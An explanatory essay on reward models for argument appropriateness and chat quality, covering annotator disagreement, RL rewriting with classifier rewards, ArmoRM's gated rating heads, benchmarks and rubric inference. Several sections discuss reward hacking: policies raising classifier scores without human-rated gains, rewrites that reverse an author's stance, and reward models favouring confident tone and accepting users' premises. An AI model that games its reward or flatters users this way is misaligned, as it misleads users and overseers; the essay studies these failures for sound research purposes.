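| Inappropriateness overall | 1,182 | 60% | 0.45 |
| Toxic emotions | 594 | 77% | 0.36 |
| Missing commitment | 735 | 69% | 0.21 |
| Missing openness (a type of missing commitment) | 658 | 71% | 0.11 |
| Missing intelligibility | 774 | 68% | 0.25 |
| Unclear meaning (a type of missing intelligibility) | 459 | 80% | 0.16 |

Unclear meaning has the highest share of identical answers in the table and nearly the lowest alpha. Most arguments are clear enough, so annotators who almost always answer "no" will usually agree. On the 20% of arguments where the three split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two annotators disagree about 13% of the time ($D_o \approx 0.13$). An alpha of 0.16 implies that chance alone would produce disagreement about 16% of the time ($D_e \approx 0.16$).

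The counts also suggest that people recognise toxic emotions more consistently than unclear writing, perhaps because clarity depends on what the reader already knows. At least one annotator found 459 arguments unclear, but the published percentages imply that all three did so for only about 10 to 30 of them. For toxic emotions, all three agreed on roughly 80 to 100 of 594.

Agreement among the same annotators also varied with the source of the arguments. For inappropriateness overall, alpha was 0.55 on debate arguments from one older collection, 0.22 on those from another, and 0.33 on question-and-answer posts. For unclear meaning, it was 0.18, 0.03 and 0.07, respectively. An average over the whole corpus can therefore hide sources on which agreement was barely better than chance.

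### What a classifier learns from disputed labels

Before training a classifier, the team had to turn three opinions into one label. They counted an argument as inappropriate if even one annotator marked it so, partly to protect minorities whom the other annotators might overlook. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all readers would call an argument unclear. With three annotators picked at random, the chance that it gets the label is

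$$1-(1-q)^3.$$

If 10% of readers would object to an argument, the chance that at least one of three annotators objects is 27%. If 20% would, it is 49%, and if half would, it is 88%. Two arguments that each confuse a fifth of readers can therefore easily get opposite labels, and a classifier that can't tell them apart does best by giving both a middling score.

Random disagreement of this kind makes a scorer less precise, but more data helps to average it out. Systematic disagreement is worse for a reward model. If one annotator is much stricter than the others, the one-vote rule means the label mostly reflects that person's standards. The classifier can learn those standards quite accurately, and a policy trained on its scores will then be optimized to meet them.

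Ziegenbein and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa to predict all 14 labels in their scheme. Its average F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.75 for a single human annotator. The human score is inflated because the one-vote rule counts any annotator's "yes" as correct.

They also trained a version on arguments with the words in random order. Its F1 for unclear meaning was 0.66, compared with 0.69 for the normal version and 0.45 for random guessing. Most of the signal for unclear meaning therefore seems to be in word choice, so a policy might raise its clarity score by changing vocabulary without making its reasoning easier to follow.

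### Training a model to rewrite arguments

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, used this classifier as part of a reward. They had no large set of bad arguments paired with good rewrites, so they couldn't simply train a model on examples. Instead they prompted an early LLaMA model with about 7 billion parameters to make arguments more appropriate with minimal changes, then trained it further with PPO on about 35,500 inappropriate arguments. The reward for a rewrite $y$ of an argument $x$ was

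$$R(x,y) = w_s\,s(x,y) + w_a\,a(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $s$ is similarity to the original, $a$ is the classifier's appropriateness score, and the weights $w_s$ and $w_a$ add up to 1. The similarity measure, BERTScore, matches the words of the two texts by their embeddings. The last term is the KL penalty, with $\beta$ about 0.0019. Under the policy that maximizes this objective, an extra 0.01 of reward multiplies a rewrite's odds by about 200, so the penalty did little to restrain the policy.

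The team trained four versions that differed only in the weights. The weights listed in the paper don't fit its formula, because they would turn the appropriateness-only run into a similarity-only run. The table therefore names each run by the criterion that weighs more. It covers 225 test arguments, all originally inappropriate. The two automatic columns give the share of rewrites the classifier accepted as appropriate and the rewrites' BERTScore similarity. The next two are human ratings from 1 to 5.

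| Version | Accepted by classifier | Similarity | Appropriateness, rated by people | Similarity, rated by people | Ranked first of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.621 | 0.620 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.1% |
| Similarity weighs more | 0.373 | 0.808 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 0.4% |
| Equal weights | 0.827 | 0.471 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 2.7% |
| Appropriateness weighs more | 0.933 | 0.359 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 29.3% |
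| Appropriateness alone | 0.960 | 0.253 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 44.9% |
| Human rewriters | 0.773 | 0.391 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 19.6% |

### Choosing the weights

The acceptance rate rises from 0.373 in the similarity-heavy run to 0.827 in the equal-weight run, probably because copying the original word for word gets full marks for similarity. Suppose the original scores 0.2 for appropriateness, and the weights are 0.6 for similarity and 0.4 for appropriateness. A copy scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.68. A perfectly appropriate rewrite scores 0.4 plus 0.6 times its similarity, so it needs a similarity of at least 0.47 to score higher than the copy.

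With equal weights, the copy scores 0.6, and a perfectly appropriate rewrite scores higher if its similarity is above 0.2. With a weight of 0.4 on similarity, the copy scores only 0.52, while a perfectly appropriate text on an unrelated subject scores 0.6. A modest change in the weights can therefore change the best strategy from near-copying to ignoring the original. The similarity-heavy run does seem to have produced near-copies, since its rewrites were appropriate less often than those of the model before PPO.

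No formula gives the right weights, and the best choice depended on how the runs were compared. Ziegenbein and colleagues took the geometric mean of the automatic scores for appropriateness, similarity and fluency, and the equal-weight version came out highest. Human readers ranked that version fourth of six on average and put the appropriateness-only version first. The similarity score may also have been a poor guide to whether meaning was preserved. The equal-weight rewrites scored as closer to the originals than the human rewrites did, but people thought the human rewrites preserved the meaning slightly better.

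### Success or reward hacking?

Fifteen native English speakers judged the rewrites, five to each rewrite or pair of rewrites. Their rankings agreed only weakly (correlation 0.31). If that is the typical correlation between two judges, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.69 for the average of five. The overall ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any one person's preference.

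The human ratings are good evidence that training on appropriateness alone made the rewrites more appropriate. Judges rated them 3.77 for appropriateness, up from 3.22 before PPO and slightly above the 3.60 for human rewrites. Since this rating rose along with the proxy score, the gain isn't reward hacking as far as appropriateness is concerned.

The equal-weight run looks more suspicious. The classifier accepted 83% of its rewrites, up from 62% before PPO, but people's average rating for appropriateness fell from 3.22 to 3.15. The classifier also accepted more of these rewrites than of the human ones, although people rated the human ones almost half a point higher. The paper says the human and automatic results are consistent, but this holds only among the four trained versions, not when the model before PPO and the human rewriters are included. The drop of 0.07 could be noise, but the human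 ratings did not improve along with the classifier's acceptance rate.

The judges also noticed that some rewrites neutralised or reversed the author's position, sometimes by changing a single word, such as "not" to "is". The paper calls these cases rare but gives no rate. In one example, the original argument was that a fetus is a living being and that a woman who has been raped should give the child up for adoption. The appropriateness-heavy version changed this to say that the decision should be left to the mother. It also turned a short argument that television is better than books into one that computers are better than television.

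The classifier scores the rewrite without comparing it to the original, so a polite argument for the opposite side can get the highest score. The similarity score offers some protection, but BERTScore compares words, and two long sentences that differ only in "not" share nearly all their words. A separate check that the rewrite still supports the same side would address the problem more directly.

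Whether a reversal counts as a failure depends partly on who is judging. Ziegenbein and colleagues asked their judges to act as moderators and choose the rewrite better suited to a debate. A moderator may reasonably prefer a calm, balanced paragraph to a furious one, even if the calm one has lost the original point. An author who opposes abortion would hardly accept a rewrite that defends it. The team gave priority to readers because inappropriate content can harm them, and acknowledged that the writer's view still needed study. That view matters more if a website offers rewrites to people before they post. Readers ranked the appropriateness-only version first 44.9% of the time, but this doesn't show whether writers would use it.

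The classifier's own figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. The reward came from one of five classifiers that the 2023 project had trained on different portions of its corpus, and the same five graded the results. The team made sure that no classifier graded an argument it had seen in training, so none could have memorized the answer. But all five had the same design and were trained on labels from the same three annotators, so they probably share many errors. Detoxify had the same problem as a check on Perspective, but to a lesser degree. Without the human study, the 0.960 would have been little evidence that readers found the rewrites better.

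### Checking each edit

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) returned to the problem with a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When they rescored the 2024 versions, the share of rewrites accepted fell from 0.960 to 0.720 for the appropriateness-only version and from 0.827 to 0.551 for the equal-weight version. They describe the differences as slight and attribute them to formatting needed for comparing texts. If formatting is the whole explanation, the classifier is very sensitive to something almost unrelated to appropriateness.

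The new policy suggests separate edits that a writer can accept or reject. Each edit has to pass three checks. It must keep the sentence's meaning close to the original, it must not make the sentence less fluent, and its pattern of deletions and additions must resemble human editing. The reward is

$$R = 0.5\,a(x') + 0.5\,\frac{\text{edits that pass}}{\text{all edits}},$$

where $x'$ is the argument after applying only the edits that pass. If three of four edits pass and the resulting argument scores 0.6 for appropriateness, the reward is 0.3 + 0.375, or 0.675. An edit that changes the meaning too much can't raise the appropriateness score, because the system never applies it. This closes off a trade that the 2024 reward allowed, in which a gain in appropriateness could pay for a large loss of similarity.

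The checks kept the edited arguments closer to the originals, but the classifier accepted far fewer of them. After one round of edits, it accepted 42%, barely more than the 40% for the same model without this training. Average similarity to the original was 0.742. Training without the checks raised acceptance to 90% but lowered similarity to 0.326, so the earlier conflict between the two criteria remained.

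Ziegenbein and colleagues then fed each edited argument back to the policy, for 11 rounds in all. Acceptance rose from 42% to 66%, while similarity to the original fell from 0.742 to 0.499. Nearly all of the individual edits still looked faithful to the sentence they changed. But from the second round on, that sentence already contained earlier edits, so small permitted changes could add up to a large one. For the same reason, a KL penalty compares a policy with its starting point and not just with its latest version.

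Three judges still preferred the 11-round version, ranking it first for 82% of arguments when compared with the one-round version, the model before training and the 2024 equal-weight version. The comparison left out the 2024 appropriateness-only version, which readers had previously liked best. Again, nobody asked the original writers for their opinion. The team recommends that writers approve every edit, and warns that automatic use could become "tone policing", especially of groups whose way of arguing differs from the training data.

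### Appropriateness in other cultures

The 2023 corpus is in English, and native English speakers annotated it. Its creators expected appropriateness to differ across cultures. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, a study of Arabic by Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), suggests that some differences even reverse the score. They collected 1,623 prompts that ask for advice or opinions on sensitive subjects such as religion and family. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated six language models' answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, with three ratings per answer.

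The Arabic annotators often complained that answers from Gemini and GPT-5 used a secular or Western frame, or presented questions the annotators considered settled as open to debate. In the 2023 scheme, refusing to consider opposing views is a fault, and the appropriateness-only rewrites often added balance. The Arabic annotators could therefore mark down a policy trained on those labels for the same balance that raised its score in English. The comparison isn't exact, since one study concerns arguments between strangers and the other chatbot advice.

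Altinisik and colleagues used attribute regression to train a scorer on the average of the three ratings. On answers from a model left out of training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the human averages and were off by 0.63 points on average. On a random sample of answers from all six models, they were off by 0.54 points on average, so an unfamiliar writing style made the scorer somewhat less accurate. The test on unseen models used the same prompts as training, so it doesn't measure how accurate the scorer is on new subjects.

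Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. On the most disputed answers, some people gave a 1 and others a 5, and both had sensible reasons. Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement. An answer rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same training target as one rated 3 by all three annotators, even though the first answer offends someone.

Answers that most people dislike can get the same score for very different reasons. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83. Annotators who gave Gemini low ratings blamed its secular or Western framing 28% of the time and factual or scriptural errors 6% of the time. Those who gave Fanar low ratings blamed such framing 6% of the time and errors, including invented sayings of the Prophet, 29% of the time. If the reward scored stance and accuracy separately, a developer could see which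 to fix, but the team's scorer returns only one number.

Using a general language model as the judge avoids collecting new ratings, but the model must then predict what people in each society find appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, a 2025 study, provides some evidence that models can do this for the United States. It compared models' estimates with about 40 human ratings for each of 555 everyday situations and found that the models were more accurate than individual people.

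The results are much worse across countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how appropriate people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a given situation. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey answers did. For a typical behaviour, the correlation between estimated and actual differences among societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closest to their estimates for the United States or a similar English-speaking country. A judge that shares these errors would tend to apply much the same standard everywhere, even if its rubric named the user's country.

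Translating the prompts into local languages helped only a little. Eriksson and colleagues tested Algeria and Saudi Arabia with the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced a reward model benchmark that covers ten languages and treats each language as one culture, so Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan all come under Arabic. A reward model could score well on the Arabic part overall and still apply Saudi norms to a user in Jordan.

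## ArmoRM: many ratings combined into one score

ArmoRM, an open reward model, sets new weights for each prompt, whereas Ziegenbein and colleagues had to choose one pair of weights for similarity and appropriateness and apply it to every argument. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe how they built ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They first trained a scorer to predict 19 separate ratings of an answer, then trained a small network, the gate, to set each rating's weight based on the prompt. They wanted people to be able to see why an answer scored well and correct the scorer if the reason was a bad one, such as length.

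### Nineteen ratings from one frozen model

ArmoRM starts from FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B that some of the same researchers had trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The team removed its final layer and froze the rest. This frozen backbone turns the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into a vector $f(x,y)$, as in the HelpSteer2 model. Each criterion $i$ has a head, a list of coefficients $w_i$ that turns the vector into a predicted rating, $r_i = w_i^{\top} f(x,y)$. The team fitted each head by attribute regression, using only the answers rated on that criterion. Because the backbone doesn't change, the 19 heads are separate linear regressions, and the team fitted them on a CPU. However, a head can use only what the backbone already represents.

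Preference training may not help a reward model much in judging clarity. *Probing Preference Representations*, a 2025 benchmark paper, measured how accurately probes could predict six qualities from the internal representations of various models. Between Llama 3 8B Instruct and FsfairX, which was trained from it, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 81.4% for harmlessness and from 54.2% to 62.9% for verbosity, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% for coherence. Preference training seems to have made harm and length much easier to detect, but coherence hardly any easier.

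The ratings come from eight public datasets:

| Dataset | Criteria | Rated examples |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 35,000 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 240,000 |
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 30,000 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability | 50,000 |
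| Prometheus | A single score | 200,000 |
| Argilla-Capybara | Overall quality | 15,000 |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | A judge's score | 13,000 |

The eighth, a set of 2,400 mathematics examples, adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction-following criterion. The team converted every scale to run from 0 to 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness separate from UltraFeedback's because 200 Americans rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, following different instructions.

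Coherence is the criterion closest to clarity. Complexity and verbosity describe how an answer is written, and readability measures how clear code is. The only safety score comes from the BeaverTails head, which covers all kinds of harm and so can't distinguish an insult from instructions for making a weapon.

### A gate that reads the prompt

The gate takes the backbone's vector for the prompt alone and passes it through three hidden layers. A final step, called softmax, turns the output into 19 weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and always add up to 1. The total score is

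$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y),$$

where $r'_i$ is the predicted rating after a correction for length. Because the gate never sees the answer, all answers to one prompt get the same weights.

Nobody told the gate what the right weights were. It learned them from about a million preference pairs drawn from ten datasets, with the backbone and the heads frozen. The loss was the Bradley–Terry loss with a scaling factor $\beta$:

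$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The factor $\beta$ is necessary because the ratings run only from 0 to 1, so the gaps between totals are small. Without it, a gap of 0.05 would give the higher-scoring response only a 51% chance of being preferred. With $\beta = 100$, its value at the start of training, the chance is 99%. Some later reward models train their preference and attribute heads together instead of in two stages.

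The HelpSteer2 guidelines rate complexity from 0, for language a child can follow, to 4, for the language of an expert. Because weights cannot be negative, more complex wording can never lower the total if the other ratings stay the same, even when a child asked the question. The gate can at most set the complexity weight close to zero, so the simpler answer has to score higher on other heads, such as helpfulness, to get a higher total.

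### Correcting for length

Most of the predicted ratings rose with predicted verbosity, so any average of them would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had zero Spearman (rank) correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With Pearson correlation, the solution would be $\lambda_i = \rho_i \sigma_i/\sigma_v$, where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the rating and verbosity, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_v$ are their standard deviations.

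Each $\lambda_i$ is fixed, but the link between length and quality varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose predicted helpfulness has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity on UltraFeedback and both have the same spread, so that $\lambda = 0.6$. On prompts where the correlation is only 0.06, as it is among HelpSteer2's human ratings, the corrected score would have a correlation of −0.48 with verbosity and so would favor short answers.

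Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a long answer gets a high verbosity rating whether its length comes from repetition or useful detail. ArmoRM's verbosity correction subtracts the same amount in both cases, even though useful detail isn't a fault.

### One answer, two totals

Suppose two users ask a chatbot how to drill out a door lock. One is studying for a locksmith's exam, and the other says the neighbours are away until Sunday. This simplified example uses only three criteria and invented numbers. An answer that explains the method is rated 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for coherence and 0.3 for safety, and its verbosity is 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, 0.25 and 0 respectively, the corrected ratings are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. A short refusal has corrected ratings of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0.

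| Prompt | Weights (helpfulness, coherence, safety) | Total for the instructions | Total for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith's exam | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Neighbours away | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

The instructions score higher under the first prompt and the refusal scores higher under the second, though the ratings are the same in both cases. In the real model the ratings would change too, because the heads take the prompt as input along with the answer. The safety rating would probably be lower under the second prompt.

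### What the ratings mean

ArmoRM learned from the first HelpSteer dataset. The guidelines and statistics for that dataset's successor, HelpSteer2, show what such ratings measure. The table reports agreement as weighted Cohen's kappa, and its last two columns give each criterion's correlation with helpfulness.

| Criterion | Agreement at first | Agreement in final data | Average rating | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 |
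|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.87 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.96 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 3.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues discarded disputed ratings. They also raised agreement by removing unreliable annotators and clarifying the guidelines, for instance on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation.

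The guidelines call the third criterion "Coherence/Clarity". A 4 means the answer is perfectly clear and consistent, a 2 means some passages are confusing or contradictory, and a 0 means nobody could understand it. Annotators also ticked boxes for repetition, contradictions and changes of style. Clarity is scored separately from truth. One sample answer, which tells a person with eczema that their body and soul may be tainted, gets 3 for coherence, 0 for correctness and a fail for safety.

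The answers averaged 3.64 out of 4, so most were already clear. This helps explain the low kappa, as it did the low alpha for unclear meaning in Ziegenbein and colleagues' corpus. It also leaves few muddled answers for training a scorer. If optimisation pushed a policy towards muddled writing, the coherence head would be scoring text unlike most of its training data.

Annotators also judged safety, but only as pass or fail, and the HelpSteer2 reward model has no separate output for it. Its 70-billion-parameter version still scored 92.8% on the safety part of RewardBench. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that helpful answers tend to be safe. If so, a separate safety rating may add less than expected on ordinary prompts.

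### RewardBench results

When ArmoRM appeared, *RewardBench* (2024) was the standard test of how reward models rank pairs of answers. Its Chat-Hard category contains pairs in which both answers look good. Its Prior Sets category comes from older preference datasets and counts half as much as the others.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
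| FsfairX, the backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| HelpSteer2 model, 340 billion parameters | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |

ArmoRM nearly matched a model more than 40 times its size. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit its design and the gate for the improvement over FsfairX, but their comparison can't show how much each contributed. ArmoRM differs from FsfairX, its backbone, in having rating heads, a gate, a length correction and additional training data. The paper has no ablation, a test that removes one part at a time. For example, the 11-point gain in reasoning could come largely from the gate's training pairs, 80,000 of which were about steps in mathematical reasoning.

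An ablation that replaced the gate with fixed weights would help show how much the gate contributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues used fixed weights for their 70-billion-parameter model: 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. It scored 88.8% on RewardBench without Prior Sets, against 90.8% for ArmoRM, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the gate's effect. The team also searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, so the 88.8% is partly the result of tuning on the test.

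### Newer benchmarks and data

ArmoRM led the RewardBench leaderboard when it was released. By September 2025 it was 24th, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists two later models of the same size at 93.1% and 93.6%, and ArmoRM at 90.8%.

By then, a higher RewardBench score had become a poor sign of a better reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher scores tended to train worse policies. Some training data also overlapped with the benchmark. The second release of the Skywork preference dataset dropped 4,957 pairs for this reason, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

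*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For most prompts the reward model must pick the right answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. A model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time would pick the right one only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

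Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in practice. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. They were much less predictive of results from PPO. In tests with 17 reward models, those scoring between roughly 50 and 68 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. When the base models differed, even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. ArmoRM's score therefore can't show how well it would train a policy built on a different base model.

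The best newer scores came from better data and a plain design. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs with only the Bradley–Terry loss. They tested them on the original RewardBench and six other tests:

| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 90.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
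| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

The smallest Skywork model scores lower than ArmoRM on both versions of RewardBench but higher on average. The Skywork models return a single number that doesn't show separate criteria, though named qualities guided the labels used to train them. For each pair in the first stage of labelling, a language model listed the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators checked some of these.

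*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, to test a system in which one model writes a rubric and another judges answers by it. On a writing benchmark unlike the training data of any model in the comparison, the system scored 63.2, against 59.8 for a strong reward model that reasons before scoring. Writing new criteria for each prompt may work somewhat better on unfamiliar material, though the lead is small.

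None of these benchmarks tests the heads separately. They only check whether the better answer gets the higher combined score, which can happen every time even if the "coherence" head mostly measures length.

### What visible weights reveal

ArmoRM gives developers more to work with than a single score. They can log all 19 ratings to trace a total that looks wrong, see whether an answer lost points for safety or correctness, and check how strongly verbosity counts against it. They can also set a head's weight to zero without any training, or retrain the gate on one graphics card.

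The coefficients can be puzzling. In a post with sample code, Wang, Xiong and colleagues ran ArmoRM on the prompt "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" and printed the three coefficients largest in magnitude. Code complexity came first with 0.199, although the prompt has nothing to do with code, followed by verbosity with −0.109 and UltraFeedback's instruction following with 0.079. The rating heads did better. They predicted scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3 for the sample answer on the HelpSteer criteria, and the human ratings were 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2.

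The training method allows this kind of mismatch. The code-complexity head learned only from answers about programming, so its score for a list of synonyms is an extrapolation. The gate's loss depends only on whether the total score ranks pairs correctly, so training gives weight to any head that improves the ranking, whatever its name. A developer who trusted the "code complexity" label would misread the score, which in ordinary prose perhaps tracks richer vocabulary or more detail.

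Correlated criteria also make it hard to determine the weights from preference data. Suppose one total gives helpfulness a weight of 0.65 and correctness 0.8, while another gives them 0.95 and 0.5. If the two ratings have the same spread and are as closely correlated as in HelpSteer2, the totals have a correlation of 0.997. Preference data can barely distinguish them, although the first seems to put more emphasis on truth and the second on usefulness. The difference would matter once a policy learned to write useful-sounding falsehoods, because the helpfulness and correctness ratings would then diverge.

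For the same reason, setting a weight to zero may not remove the quality from the total. If the helpfulness head has learned to reward length, deleting the verbosity head leaves that reward in place. In ArmoRM, deleting it would strengthen the preference for longer responses, since verbosity is usually subtracted from the total.

A large weight also doesn't mean a large effect. Suppose two lists of synonyms score 0.50 and 0.51 for code complexity. With a weight of 0.199, that criterion adds only 0.002 to the gap between them. If they differ by 0.3 on instruction following, its weight of 0.079 adds 0.024, or 12 times as much. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, therefore propose measuring a head's influence on a pair of answers by its contribution,

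$$c_i = g_i(x)\,\big|r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big|.$$

They tested the idea on a similar model with 20 unnamed heads, trained only on preference pairs. For each head, they selected the examples that ranked highest by weight, score difference or contribution. On Reddit data, the head preferred the same answer as the full model in 78% of the examples selected by weight, 86% of those selected by score difference and 93% of those selected by contribution. This measure tends to favour contribution, since a head that adds a lot to the gap between two answers' scores will usually agree with the full model. As a stricter check, they removed the head to see whether the model's choice changed. It changed in about 8% of the examples under all three methods, so the choice seldom depended on one head alone, even in that head's most typical examples.

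Wang, Mu and colleagues then asked a language model to describe in words what each head rewards. On new Reddit examples, a head's contributions had a correlation of only 0.42 with a language model's judgements of whether the description applied. ArmoRM's heads have an advantage because their names come from real rating instructions, but the Reddit result is still a reason to check each name against examples before relying on it.

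Wang, Xiong and colleagues also expected interpretability to help prevent reward hacking. In their example, a developer could notice that a scorer bases 60% of its judgement on length and change that. They didn't train a policy against ArmoRM in the paper, before or after such a change, so that benefit remains untested.

### Searching for the rubric behind a score

ArmoRM makes a scorer readable by building it from named parts. In March 2026 a team at OpenAI tried to explain reward models that have no named parts. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, introduced ARGO, which searches for a written rubric that leads a judge to the same preferences as a given reward model. The search minimises

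$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right].$$

The two probabilities are the reward model's and the judge's estimates of how likely the first answer is to be better. If the reward model gives 80% and the judge 60%, the divergence is 0.09. If the judge instead gives 30%, and so prefers the second answer, the divergence is 0.53.

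A language model proposes rubrics, and a judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to propose the rubrics whose results most closely match those of the reward model being described. The system also rewrites the language model's instructions based on earlier attempts. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, used rubrics as the reward itself.

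Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One was trained on the judgments of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and valued usable content "even if" it had "minor inaccuracies". It also described a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the expert model favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two groups also judged different prompts and answers, so their differing preferences may explain only part of the difference between the rubrics.

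A developer might not have thought to give ArmoRM a head for "accepts the user's premise", but ARGO can find such a criterion without anyone naming it beforehand. In another test on a reward model for web pages, the rubric ranked visual layout above working controls, and the reward model did prefer a better-looking page with broken buttons.

For the ordinary users' reward model, judges using ARGO's rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, so roughly a quarter of the preferences remained unexplained. Rubrics trained on the users' raw choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. Rubrics trained on the reward model's labels would also have had an advantage if the test, like the main experiments, measured agreement with that model.

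Different rubrics could also produce nearly the same preferences, much as different weights on helpfulness and correctness produce nearly the same totals. A rubric can therefore predict the scorer's choices well even if the scorer arrives at them in some other way.

Early in the search, rubrics for the expert reward model had rules such as a cap on the total for unsafe instructions. Later ones gave explicit weights, including 10% for clarity and structure and 5% for safety. The most accurate rubrics dropped most of the rules and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. ARGO's best descriptions therefore list the qualities the scorer rewards but not how it trades one against another, which ArmoRM shows. Sodhi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether training a policy on a rubric with an unwanted preference deleted would remove the behaviour.

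## SMORM and reWordBench: unfamiliar prompts and reworded answers

ArmoRM's designers hoped that separate ratings would help people prevent reward hacking, but they didn't test this by training a policy. Zhang and colleagues did in 2025, using their own reward model, SMORM (Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), and prompts from a different source than its training data. They expected that a reward model also trained to predict separate ratings would be harder to exploit through a single shortcut, such as padding.

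### One backbone, two heads

Like ArmoRM, SMORM has a backbone that turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a vector $f(x,y)$. From this vector, a preference head with coefficients $w_S$ computes one overall score, and an attribute head with coefficients $W_M$ computes a rating for each criterion, such as the five in HelpSteer2. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the attribute regression loss:

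$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^{\top}(f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_M^{\top} f(x',y') - \mathbf{r} \rVert^2.$$

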